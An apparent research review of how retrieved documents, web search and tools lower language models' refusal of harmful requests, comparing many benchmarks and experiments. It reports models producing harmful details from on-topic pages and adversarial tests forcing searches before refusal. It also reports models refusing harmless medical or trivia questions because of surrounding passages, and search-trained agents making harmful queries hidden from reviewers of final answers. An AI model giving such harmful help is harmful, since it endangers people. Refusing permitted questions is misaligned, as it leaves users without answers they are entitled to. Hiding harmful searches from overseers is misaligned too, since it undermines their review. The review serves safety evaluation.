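*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested eight open models on 320 harmful requests, using the same general safety prompt throughout. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The mean score was 1.80 with no web page, 2.47 when the researchers pasted a page into the prompt, and 2.66 when the model fetched the page with a tool. The share of responses scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% with a fetched one.

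Nawal and colleagues then kept the instruction to fetch a page and answer from it, but substituted pages on unrelated subjects. The mean score fell to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page at all. So the instruction alone did not make these models more harmful. It could still contribute to harm when the page is relevant, since an irrelevant page may give the model nothing to report.

Instructions can also make a system safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A system prompt is text the operator puts at the start of every conversation. If testers change the system prompt when they add documents, they may attribute the prompt's effect to the documents, or miss a real effect of the documents because the new prompt cancels it.

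### How much the judges could have distorted the result

An and colleagues compared Llama Guard 2 with HarmBench's own judge model and found that the two agreed on 85% of responses. The 15% disagreement is larger than most of the rates in the table. Llama Guard 2 also probably did not err equally often in both conditions. Short refusals are easy to label, and it labeled 99.7% of Llama-3-8B's responses safe when there were no documents. A summary of encyclopedia passages about poisons or extremist groups is harder to label, and a judge model may flag it because of its subject. Some of the measured increase could therefore be false alarms, but Llama Guard 2 could just as well have missed harmful details in long responses. People would have to label a sample from each condition to determine which error was more common, because a comparison with another judge model cannot settle this.

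Labels on the documents are a bigger worry. The researchers manually removed false alarms from the passages that both of their judge models had flagged, so they only corrected labels from unsafe to safe. Nawal and colleagues later gave the judge model Llama Guard 3 web pages without the user's request, and it flagged only 39.4% of the pages that another model had rated as directly enabling the harmful act.

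Suppose that An and colleagues' labelling was equally poor and caught only 39.4% of the truly unsafe sets. There would then have been about 752 unsafe sets instead of 296, with 456 of them mislabelled as safe. If Llama-3-8B responded unsafely to 31.5% of the mislabelled sets, as it did to the known unsafe ones, they would account for about 144 of the 418 unsafe responses. The other 274 would come from about 4,840 truly safe sets, a rate of 5.7%, which is still nearly 20 times the rate without documents. For mislabelled sets to explain the entire increase, the judges would have had to miss about four in every five unsafe sets. This is unlikely, since they saw the question as well as the passages, but the 82% figure is only approximate because it depends on imperfect labels.

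An and colleagues tested only one retriever and one collection of documents, and they note that a collection of social media posts might cause different failures. They also left out models trained specifically for retrieval, such as Cohere's Command R. In their attack tests, adversarial prompts optimised to defeat a model's refusals without documents mostly failed once the model also received documents.

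### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are now more than two years old, so their results may not hold for current models. Smaller open models have shown similar increases in other tests. *SafeSearch* (2025), for example, found that the safest model it examined gave harmful responses 1.9% of the time without search and 11.2% with it, and that plain retrieval was typically worse. No public result appears to compare how often the leading companies' newest models give harmful help on the same questions with web search on and off.

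OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for difficult chat conversations and, separately, for tasks in which the model can take actions. The two sets of prompts differ, so comparing the results doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. OpenAI's earlier cards included a test called "Search and Function-Calling", but it measured resistance to hostile instructions in retrieved text, and OpenAI has retired it because recent models scored close to the maximum. The contents list of Anthropic's card has entries for harmful requests in single messages, longer conversations and agent tasks, but none for a comparison with and without search.

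Nawal and colleagues included six older closed models. They compared responses without a page to responses with a page that argued against the harmful act, such as a safety warning. The mean score rose for all six models, but the rise for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet was only 0.07 to 0.09 points, too little to matter much in practice. Claude Sonnet had scored 1.00 without a page, the lowest possible score, so it could only stay the same or get worse. The score rose by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. The eight open models rose by 0.45 on average.

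The closest thing to a paired test of 2026 frontier models uses pictures instead of documents. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models that can read images. Each harmful request came with a picture, such as a photograph of a pickpocket with a question about how to do the same. The models responded once without tools and once with four tools for zooming in, listing the objects in the picture, reading text and running code. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was a refusal, and its labels matched human labels 97% of the time.

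All eleven models had a higher rate of failing to refuse with tools than without them, on each of the three test sets. The average failure rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 27.1% to 31.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These increases are much smaller than Llama-3-8B's, but these models are far more capable, so a failure by one of them could help a user more.

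Unlike An and colleagues, Takehi and colleagues also controlled for prompt wording. They tested five commercial models with a minimal prompt and a more structured one, each with and without tools. Tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 percentage points under the minimal prompt and by 4.2 under the structured one. Changing the prompt's structure made a difference of at most 0.5 points, so the wording was not the main cause of the increase.

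A further experiment replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture. The failure rate was 34.2%, compared with 34.0% for the real tool. The models therefore failed more often than they did without a tool, even when the tool gave them no new information. Similarly, Llama-3-8B wrote most of its car-chase guide from points that were in none of its retrieved passages.

Failures were also more common when a model had called more tools, even among requests that it refused without them. Takehi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that tool results make the harmful request less prominent. But the causation could partly run the other way, since a model that is about to refuse may be less likely to zoom in on the picture first. Repeating the original request and picture just before the final response lowered the failure rate by 7.6% on average. This is better evidence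 for their explanation because the researchers controlled what the model received.

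## Finding which part of the context causes the change

A question sent with retrieved documents differs from a bare question in at least four ways, and most tests change all of them at once:

- The answer: a document may contain the harmful information, so that the model only has to repeat it.
- The topic: articles about explosives may make a model readier to discuss explosives, even if they don't explain how to make any.
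- The length: a few articles can make a prompt hundreds of times longer than a bare question.
- The instruction: a request to answer from sources resembles a summarising task, which safety training may not have covered.

The remedy depends on which part of the context causes the change. If the cause is the answers in the retrieved articles, filtering out dangerous articles would help. If it is the instruction in the prompt template, rewriting the template would help. If it is the topic, there is no easy fix, because retrievers are designed to find documents on the topic of the query.

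### The same questions with four sets of documents

In September 2026, Indira Saravanan and Fraser published RAG-Safety-Bench to separate some of these causes. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read Wikipedia articles and write harmful questions that each article could answer. This gave them 987 questions in 20 categories, but nearly a third were about explosives, so they cut the set to a more balanced 346 with at most 20 per category. Five open models then answered every question in four conditions:

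- no documents
- one article that contains the answer
- articles on the same topic that do not contain the answer, usually three
- random articles on harmless subjects, such as climate change and birds, also usually three

A further model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the articles. The researchers kept a question only if the on-topic articles did not answer it even in part.

They measured accuracy separately from harm. Claude Opus 4.7 compared each response with a summary of the answer in the article and marked it accurate if it conveyed at least one specific part of that answer. Two people who checked 100 of these labels agreed with 95% and 96% of them. The table gives the accuracy on the harmful questions and, in the last column for comparison, on 1,000 harmless questions when the answer was in the documents.

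| Model | No documents | Answer present | On topic, no answer | Random | Harmless questions, answer present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 87.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% | 84.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% | 91.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% | 82.4% |

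An article containing the answer made the models roughly three to six times as likely to give that answer. All five could use documents well, so none looked safe just because it couldn't read its sources, unlike Gemma-7B in the Bloomberg test. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1 withheld more than half of the harmful answers in the articles, though they found about nine in ten of the harmless ones.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser had expected the models that were best at harmless questions to give the most harmful answers too. The correlation was negative (−0.70), which might mean that more capable models also have better safeguards. But with only five models, a correlation this strong would turn up by chance about one time in five.

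### Which responses the judge models flagged

Accuracy is an imperfect measure of harm because the reference answer came from one article. A model that describes a different way to poison someone scores as inaccurate. Qwen's general advice on dispersing a chemical agent was one such answer. The researchers therefore also reported the majority verdict of their three judge models.

By this measure, the answer-bearing article produced the most harm in every model. With on-topic articles, the rates for Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about the same as without documents, or lower. Phi's rate was slightly above its very low rate without documents. Only Qwen became noticeably more harmful with on-topic articles than without documents, though it was still much less harmful than with the answer-bearing article. Random articles led to the safest responses in all five models.

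Qwen's accuracy rose by only 1.4 percentage points, or about five questions, with on-topic articles, so most of its added harm must have come from responses that didn't match the reference answer. An operator who checked only for leaks of known dangerous facts would have missed those responses.

Qwen also fell in the ranking, from third safest of the five models without documents to least safe with on-topic articles and with the answer. Phi was the safest with and without documents, so the ranking without documents was right about the safest model but badly wrong about Qwen.

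The harm rates were generally lower than the accuracy figures. The judges did not rate some accurate responses about historical events or nonviolent crimes as harmful, though the researchers thought they probably should have. In other accurate responses, the model called its answer educational but still gave the details.

### Why random documents make a model look safe

The low rates with random articles don't show that the models recognised the questions as harmful. Without documents, Phi-4 refused a question about a method of causing fatal car crashes because the subject was dangerous. Given random articles, it apologised that they were about gardening and did not mention the subject. The template had told it to use only the documents, so it could follow that instruction without considering harm.

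Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the refusals by reason, and refusals citing missing information generally became more common from the on-topic condition to the random one. The exact counts are uncertain because two human annotators agreed with only about 85% of Claude's labels. In nearly all the disagreements, the annotators thought the response was not a refusal. For example, Phi-4 sometimes wrote that it had no documents on the subject, then answered from general knowledge.

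Irrelevant documents can also make models decline harmless questions. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) gave models trivia questions with documents retrieved for a different question. Gemma3-27B declined to answer 97.6% of the questions it had answered correctly without documents. The version without instruction training declined only 3.8% of the questions it could answer unaided. In the Bloomberg test, random passages cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy on harmless questions from 65.2% to 0.3%.

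A model that won't answer a trivia question because its retrieved documents are irrelevant will also give little harmful help, but only until the retriever finds something relevant. Phi-4 gave 3.2% of the harmful answers when it had random articles and 41.0% when it had articles containing those answers.

The random condition is also a weak test of length. If length alone caused the harm, random articles should have raised it as much as on-topic ones, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude from the low rates that a long context is not enough to cause it. However, the complaints about missing information could have hidden an effect of length. In one example the researchers print, the random articles were also much shorter, at about 8,300 characters compared with about 33,900 for the on-topic ones.

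### Reconciling the result with the Bloomberg test

An and colleagues found that 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses came with passages labelled safe, which seems to contradict a test in which on-topic articles did little harm to most models. The contradiction arises partly because passages labelled safe were so common in the Bloomberg test that they would accompany most unsafe responses even if they had no effect. If Llama-3.1-8B had received the answer for 5.3% of questions and on-topic articles for the rest, the same mix as in the Bloomberg test, the accuracy figures above imply that about 65% of its harmful answers would have come with on-topic articles. Yet it was less likely to give such answers with those articles than with no documents.

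The better evidence from Bloomberg is that Llama-3-8B's unsafe-response rate rose from 0.3% without documents to 7.9% with safe ones. That rise would mean unsafe responses to about 26 more of the 346 questions in RAG-Safety-Bench, enough to be a real difference that needs explaining.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. RAG-Safety-Bench asks for specific information and excludes requests to write harmful content or to give legal, medical or similar advice. If the articles lack the requested fact, a model can report that. The Bloomberg set included requests such as the guide to escaping the police, which a model can start writing from almost any passage about car chases.

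The two tests also defined safe documents differently. The Bloomberg rule counted a set as unsafe only if both judges found a harmful answer, so sets with a partial answer could easily pass as safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded partial answers from their on-topic articles. This difference matters because in 42% of their questions, the "answer present" article itself held only part of the answer. The Bloomberg passages were probably also closer to the questions than the on-topic articles were, because a retriever had picked the best matches out of 20 million. For example, the on-topic articles for a question about bombs that defeat armoured vehicles included one on blast walls.

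The models also differed. In a third test, Nawal and colleagues gave three of the same models web pages that argued against the harmful act. On their scale from 1 to 5, Qwen2.5-7B's mean harm score rose from 1.97 without a page to 2.90 with one. Gemma-3-12B's score barely changed (2.02 to 1.97), and Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 1.76 to 1.93. The Llama figure is less reliable because nearly half of that model's responses contained only a call to the page-fetching tool. Still, two groups using different questions and judges both found that Qwen was vulnerable and Gemma was not. Three small Qwen models account for about 72% of the total rise across the eight open models that Nawal and colleagues tested, so an average over models depends heavily on which models are included.

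The choice of judge is a less likely explanation. Bloomberg used Llama Guard 2 alone, and a single judge might flag more responses than a majority of three. But in RAG-Safety-Bench, the newer Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.1% of responses, while the majority flagged 17.4%.

### Topic without the answer

Nawal and colleagues also have the most direct evidence that topic matters. The rise in harm disappeared with unrelated pages but not with on-topic pages that opposed the harmful act. Averaged over the eight open models, the score was 1.80 without a page, 2.25 with opposing pages and 2.91 with pages that directly enabled the act. Some of the difference between opposing and enabling pages could come from their length or source, which the researchers could not match.

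In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when it had no page, but wrote a detailed one when given a fire warden's guide to evacuating a building and reporting incidents. The harmful details in such responses were often absent from the page, so the model must have supplied them. When the researchers masked the topic's key words but left the page's disapproving tone, the models went back to refusing. This is stronger evidence about the cause than comparing different pages, because most of the text stayed the same.

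### Length

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) provide the best control for length in *LongSafety* (the benchmark, not the training set of the same name). They paired each of 400 harmful instructions with random words, an irrelevant text and a relevant text, all of the same length. All four models they tested were least safe with the relevant text. Random words and irrelevant text gave similar results.

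They then varied the length of the text, starting with the most relevant paragraphs and adding less relevant ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini lost most of their safety within the first 500 words and changed little after that, as one would expect if relevance matters more than length. Two Llama-3.1 models kept getting less safe as the text grew, so length may matter for some models, although the longer texts also contained more relevant material in total.

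The texts in this benchmark were not always benign, since workers had searched the web for keywords such as "money laundering". The benchmark also scored safety more strictly when a text was included. A model had to respond safely twice, once with the instruction before the text and once with it after. Llama-3.1-8B was safe on 74.2% of the bare instructions but on only 13.4% of those with a text. Two independent tries at 74.2% would both succeed 55% of the time, so the stricter rule explains some of the drop but far from all of it.

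*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer contexts, padding harmful tasks for tool-using models with up to 200,000 random tokens, and in one case 800,000. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. The paper's summary reports that Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10%, but its results section describes only a halving.

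These changes don't measure harm directly. At 200,000 tokens Grok could no longer do even harmless tasks, so its failure to refuse a harmful one may have done no harm. The researchers also doubt that safety training caused GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals. Five retrieved paragraphs come to perhaps one or two thousand tokens, far below the lengths at which these models broke down. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) nevertheless identifies length itself as a primary cause of lost safety, even when the added text is harmless.

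### When documents cause needless refusals

Retrieved documents can also make a model refuse questions it should answer. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces RAGREFUSE, a test set of 2,970 samples from medicine, chemistry, law and three other fields. Each sample combines a harmless or harmful question with three, five or seven passages, some or all of which may be harmful. For example, a clinician's question about evaluating chest pain might come with two ordinary medical passages and one about forging a medical certificate.

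Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions in the test portion, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama's refusals rose steeply with the number of harmful passages, whereas sets of entirely harmless passages made little difference. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B also gave 41.3% of the harmful answers that it found in an article. So the same model can refuse a harmless question because of the passages beside it and answer a dangerous one using an encyclopedia article. An operator who measures only harm could make a system safer by that measure while causing it to refuse legitimate questions from doctors and chemists.

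Missing information may again explain some of the 53.4%. The prompt limited the models to the passages, and a set of only harmful passages may not contain the answer to a harmless question. The judge model's instructions also listed "I don't have" among the usual signs of a refusal.

Maskey and colleagues reduced these refusals by changing the model's internal state during generation. They averaged its states for harmless questions it answered, subtracted the average for harmless questions it refused, and added the difference as the model wrote its response. Llama's refusal rate fell to 4.3% and Qwen's to zero. They say the method preserves refusals of harmful questions, but their table of results covers only harmless ones. Pushing a model away from refusal could easily make it refuse fewer harmful questions too.

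### What happens inside the model

The success of this method suggests that refusal depends partly on a fairly simple feature of the model's internal state. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) divides the process into recognition and refusal. In each layer of a language model, an attention component brings in information from other parts of the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position. The paper measures how well the attention signal separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and how strongly the MLP then pushes the model towards refusing. The attention signal can identify harm even when the push towards refusal comes late. Harmless prompts that a model refused had higher recognition scores than those it answered.

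When a model gives a harmful answer with retrieved documents, it may have failed either to recognise the request as harmful or to refuse it. An and colleagues suspect that on-topic passages make a request look acceptable, in which case recognition should fall. If recognition stays high and only the push towards refusal weakens, a monitor that reads the recognition signal could still catch the request. Harmful passages might cause the needless refusals in RAGREFUSE by raising the recognition score of an innocent question.

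Yeh and Li compared internal states with and without documents, but only for harmless questions. Random documents shifted the state at the end of the prompt a lot, and the larger the shift, the more often the model declined to answer. Relevant documents shifted it much less. This supports the view that refusals with random documents come from a separate response to useless sources. It is weak evidence about harmful questions, where a small shift might be enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

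### How much the judges disagree

The three judge models in RAG-Safety-Bench agreed only moderately, with an overall kappa of 0.56 when the accuracy labels count as a fourth judge. LlamaGuard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, which means, given how often each flagged a response, that they disagreed on about 10% of responses. ShieldGemma disagreed with each of them on roughly 14% to 16%, nearly as many as the 17.4% that the majority called unsafe.

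This much disagreement between the judges can't explain the effect of answer-bearing articles, which appears under every judge and in the accuracy figures. It matters more for the on-topic condition. With 346 questions, a rate near 10% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, before counting any error by the judges. The rates described as "about baseline" for Gemma, Llama and Ministral could therefore have risen slightly, and Phi's slight rise could be noise.

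Retrieval can also affect the judge. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five judge models on the same responses with and without the retrieved passages. Adding the passages changed 8.4% of the verdicts on average. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand, and 64% were from right to wrong. A single passage was enough to cause such changes.

This seems to be a reason to show the judge only the question and the response, as in the Bloomberg test. But Lu and colleagues point out that such a judge may flag a response that repeats an attack from the source only to explain how to defend against it. Their own judge's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.6% without its summary of the source. Both errors could differ between conditions, which is another reason for people to label a sample from each condition.

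### A procedure for attributing a rise to one cause

RAG-Safety-Bench has the same gap as the Bloomberg test. Both changed the instruction along with the documents, and neither included a condition with the new instruction but no documents. Separating the causes would require asking the same model every question under at least six conditions. The rates here are invented.

| Instruction | Documents | Unsafe-response rate |
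|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 2% |
| Use the sources | None | 3% |
| Neutral | On topic, no answer | 6% |
| Use the sources | On topic, no answer | 11% |
| Use the sources | Unrelated, same length | 2% |
| Use the sources | Answer present, same length | 40% |

The neutral instruction could be "Answer the question". The other instruction should let the model use its own knowledge as well as any sources provided, because "use only the documents" leaves the model nothing to answer from when there are no documents. Switching between these two wordings made almost no difference in the Bloomberg test, so using the more permissive one should have little effect on the results. An operator whose system uses the strict wording should test that too.

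In this example, the instruction alone adds 1 percentage point and the on-topic documents alone add 4. Together they add 9, so the remaining 4 points come from the combination:

$$(11 - 6) - (3 - 2) = 4$$

Rewriting the template would help but not solve the problem, because it would lower the rate from 11% to 6% at best. The effect of topic is 9 points, the difference in rate between on-topic and unrelated documents under the same instruction. An answer in the documents adds another 29 points.

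To measure the effect of length, testers can lengthen the unrelated documents and see whether the rate changes. They also need harmless questions that the model can answer without documents. If the model stops answering those too when given unrelated documents, the low rate reflects missing information and can't rule out an effect of length. For the same reason, testers should record refusals because of harm separately from complaints about the sources.

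Finally, the testers should count how many questions changed in each direction, since the net rise alone can mislead. Suppose ten more questions get harmful answers with documents than without. If ten changed from safe to harmful and none changed back, chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 500 tests. If 20 became harmful and ten became safe, the net rise is still ten, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in ten tests.

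## Models that decide for themselves what to search for

In most of the tests so far, the researchers or a retriever chose the documents, and the model only read them. A searching agent is a model that writes its own search queries and reads the results, possibly many times. *SafeSearch* describes the process step by step. With the notation adapted slightly, the model at step *t* reads the context

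$$C_t = (i, q, s_1, D_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}, D_{t-1})$$

where *i* and *q* are the instruction and the user's question as before, each *s* is a search query that the model wrote and each *D* is the set of documents that came back. The context also includes any reasoning the model wrote along the way. The model then writes either its final response or another search query $s_t$. If it writes a query, the retriever returns $D_t = R(s_t)$, and the software adds both to the context for the next step.

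An agent's searches form a loop, in which the model's output at one step affects what it reads at the next. The retrieved documents so depend on the model as well as on the question and the collection, which alone determined them in the simpler pipeline. An operator who switches models changes the documents too, and two runs on the same question can retrieve different pages if the model samples its queries. Testers therefore can't list the documents for a test question in advance. Theorems about joining secure parts also often need extra conditions when there is feedback.

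An agent can search for a harmless reason and still give a harmful answer. In an example from *SafeSearch*, a user asks how to kidnap someone, and the agent looks up recent cases to explain the legal consequences. The reports describe how the kidnappers worked, and the agent may then summarise those methods instead.

The loop also gives the model an extra chance to stop, since the model can decline to search. Nawal and colleagues gave eleven models harmful requests and let them choose whether to retrieve anything. Ten models retrieved something for at least 5% of the requests, and six for at least 26.7%.

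*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), a later study by the same group, measured separately how often models opened a page and how often they then gave a harmful response. Each request included a link to a page that directly helped with the harmful act. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened the page for 21.3% of English requests and gave a harmful response in 44.4% of those cases. Claude Sonnet 4 opened it for 49.2% and gave a harmful response in 21.4% of those cases. Multiplying the two rates gives similar overall harmful-response rates, about 9.5% for Haiku and 10.5% for Sonnet. Lowering them would mainly require Haiku to handle opened pages more safely and Sonnet to refuse before opening them.

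Whether a model opened a page also depended on the language of the request. Four commercial models opened it for 39.1% of English requests on average, but for 70.9% of the same requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. An operator who tests only in English could badly underestimate how often an agent looks for harmful material.

### Five small models with Wikipedia and the web

For *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, first posted in May 2025, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues built agents from five small models. One agent searched Wikipedia, and two searched the web through DuckDuckGo, using different software frameworks (Agno and AutoGen). They also tested "uncensored" versions of the four open models without retrieval. The makers of these versions had removed the internal directions that produce refusals.

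Two of the four benchmarks covered harm, using 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest and 250 harmful web tasks from SafeArena. The other two, BBQ and part of AIR-Bench, covered social bias. A judge model, Prometheus, scored the responses. The table gives refusal rates with 95% confidence intervals for one benchmark of each kind. The web agent is the AutoGen version.

| Benchmark and model | Aligned, no retrieval | Uncensored, no retrieval | Aligned, Wikipedia agent | Aligned, web agent |
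|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ: Qwen2.5-3B | 90% ± 6 | 13% ± 8 | 79% ± 9 | 79% ± 9 |
| BBQ: LLaMA3.2-3B | 80% ± 5 | 74% ± 6 | 50% ± 7 | 45% ± 7 |
| BBQ: Gemma3-4B | 96% ± 3 | 75% ± 6 | 52% ± 7 | 46% ± 7 |
| BBQ: Mistral0.3-7B | 95% ± 4 | 93% ± 4 | 84% ± 6 | 83% ± 6 |
| BBQ: GPT-4o-mini | 91% ± 4 | – | 84% ± 5 | 70% ± 7 |
| SafeArena: Qwen2.5-3B | 90% ± 8 | 10% ± 4 | 62% ± 12 | 72% ± 12 |
| SafeArena: LLaMA3.2-3B | 82% ± 6 | 58% ± 8 | 65% ± 8 | 61% ± 8 |
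| SafeArena: Gemma3-4B | 88% ± 6 | 24% ± 7 | 63% ± 8 | 57% ± 8 |
| SafeArena: Mistral0.3-7B | 86% ± 8 | 46% ± 11 | 57% ± 11 | 47% ± 11 |
| SafeArena: GPT-4o-mini | 75% ± 8 | – | 68% ± 9 | 63% ± 9 |

Every model refused less often as an agent. On SafeArena, the drop in refusals ranged from 7 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia to 39 points for Mistral with the web. GPT-4o-mini's intervals overlap on that benchmark, so the evidence that its refusals dropped is weaker.

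The paper claims that aligned agents often behave less safely than uncensored models without retrieval. On BBQ, the LLaMA and Gemma agents refused much less than their uncensored versions. Mistral's agents also refused less, but by a smaller margin, while Qwen's refused far more. On the two harm benchmarks, no agent in the main comparison refused less than its uncensored version, although Mistral's web agent came within one point on SafeArena. In a separate experiment with a retriever that compares vectors, the LLaMA agent refused 36% of SafeArena tasks and the uncensored model refused 54%, but the paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures.

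The BBQ result is also less alarming than it sounds. The researchers had shortened the benchmark's scenarios into questions such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries, which a model with web access can answer from employment statistics without harming anyone. Comparison with an uncensored model is also a weak test of safety on this benchmark, because the uncensored Mistral still refused 93% of the questions.

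Fewer refusals did not always mean more harm. On XSTest, LLaMA's refusal rate fell from 98% to 88% with the AutoGen web agent, but its safety score hardly changed (4.96 to 4.88 out of 5). On SafeArena, Qwen's safety score fell much further, from 4.82 to 3.67. However, the SafeArena scoring guide reserves a 5 for explicit refusals that give a reason, so the score partly measures refusal as well.

### One page was enough

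Yu and colleagues then varied how much the agent retrieved, using only LLaMA3.2-3B. Most of the drop in refusals and safety scores appeared when the agent made just one search and read one page. Four rounds of searching, with ten documents per round, lowered both only slightly further. In the Bloomberg test, by contrast, more documents generally reduced safety more.

Better searching did not restore safety either. The researchers used software that optimises search queries, which raised recall (the share of needed documents that appear in the first five results) from 16.8% to 49.7% on a fact-checking dataset. The improved agent was often slightly safer than the original, but still less safe than the model without retrieval. It is unknown how much the searches improved for harmful questions.

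Nawal and colleagues found no increase in harm when the model was given a page about an unrelated subject, so Yu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the mere presence of retrieved text weakens safety. A model that writes its own queries will usually find something on the topic, even if it misses the particular documents that a fact-checker needs. Whether the text is on topic could therefore explain both results.

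On 250 benign prompts, LLaMA's safety score was 4.39 without retrieval and 4.45 with web access, a difference well within chance (p ≈ 0.47). So web access did not make its answers to ordinary questions noticeably more harmful. The score measured harm, so we can't tell from it whether the agent refused more harmless requests.

Wikipedia access reduced refusals less in larger models. On SafeArena, the refusal rate fell by 58 percentage points for the smallest Gemma model (1 billion parameters) and by 21 for the largest (27 billion). On XSTest, it fell by 31 and 6 points. *SafeSearch* found no clear increase in harm when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model could choose its own searches. On one test set, the model gave harmful responses to 10.5% of questions without search and 11.8% with it. On another, the rates were 8.8% and 7.9%. Always adding documents roughly doubled the no-search rates, to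 21.7% and 17.3%.

The developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also found that giving the Beam model search and browsing tools slightly lowered the share of harmful requests it refused or redirected, from 88.9% without them.

### How much safety prompts recovered

The cheapest repair is to tell the agent to be careful. Yu and colleagues added instructions to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before writing a query, and to check the answer afterwards. Averaging the paper's figures over all five models and three agents gives these refusal rates:

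| Benchmark | No retrieval | Agents | Agents with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeArena | 84% | 61% | 73% |
| XSTest | 97% | 80% | 86% |

The prompts therefore recovered about half of the lost refusals on SafeArena and just over a third on XSTest. Results varied a lot between agents. On SafeArena, LLaMA's AutoGen agent returned to its original refusal rate of 82%, while Mistral's Agno web agent went from 57% to 55%. On XSTest, GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia refused less with the safety prompt (76%) than without it (85%). An operator would have to test the prompt on their particular agent. They would also have to check that it doesn't cause needless refusals, because this study sent its benign prompts to an agent without the safety instructions.

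### Does searching matter apart from the documents?

Yu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the loss of refusals. Retrieved text may turn the task into summarising sources, or instructions to retrieve and answer may weaken the effect of the model's safety training. If either is right, both the act of searching and the pages it returns could affect whether the model refuses.

Nawal and colleagues tested this with identical pages. Models had a mean harm score of 2.66 out of 5 when they fetched the page for the harmful request, and 2.44 when they fetched it for a harmless request and received the harmful one afterwards. Adding a harmless turn before the usual request lowered the score by only about 0.10, so the extra turn explains less than half of the difference. The researchers think a model becomes less likely to refuse a request once it has acted on it. Five of the six closed models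 showed the same effect, some only barely, but DeepSeek-V3 showed the opposite.

Separating the fetch from the request works when the operator knows which page the user needs. It doesn't suit a searching agent, because the agent has to read the request before it can write a query. It also leaves harm well above the level seen when the model is given no page.

Tools can affect a model's refusals before the model has used them. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models harmful tasks under several conditions. A system prompt encouraging tool use made little difference by itself, but listing the available tools lowered every model's refusal rate, even when the model was told to reply in ordinary text. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 94.1% to between 39.5% and 55.1%, depending on the system prompt, while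 Gemma-4-12B's fell only from 93.5% to between 85.0% and 87.1%.

These tools carried out actions, so the size of the effect may differ for search. Some of the fall could also come from a change in measurement, because a judge model scored the conversations without tools, while the researchers checked the conversations with tools for harmful tool calls.

When tools were present, the models' internal states still differed between harmful and harmless requests, but the models needed a much stronger signal of harm to refuse than they did without tools.

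### Training a model to search better

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models when to search and what to search for. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion this way. Earlier instruction tuning had taught all of the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The new training used only harmless factual questions. It rewarded correct answers and proper formatting, with partial credit if the search had found the right answer. No part of the reward concerned safety.

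The researchers then gave the models harmful requests. A judge model scored refusal, the safety of the answer and the safety of each search query, all from 0 to 100. With a local copy of Wikipedia, the trained models refused as strongly as before, scoring 92.5 against 91.8 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 97.1 against 96.2 for Llama. With web search, refusal fell slightly, from 95.8 to 91.1 for Qwen and from 98.8 to 97.2 for Llama. But the trained Llama's queries scored only about 40 for safety. An operator who read only its final answers would not notice that it had searched for harmful material.

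The damage was greater in an adversarial test that made the model search before it could refuse. For the trained Qwen with web search, the worst version of this test lowered answer safety from 91.0 to 62.1. The models also went on to make further harmful searches. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose while query safety under this test fell. This makes sense, because a query that closely follows the question usually finds the answer, whether or not the question is harmful.

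Much of the reported fall in query safety comes from the adversarial test, and a smaller part comes from training the models to search. The paper's summary reports a fall of up to 68.6% relative to the instruction-tuned models, but that figure matches the trained Qwen's own fall, from 72.3 without the test to 22.7 with it. The instruction-tuned Qwen scored 36.1 under a version of the same test, before any training in search.

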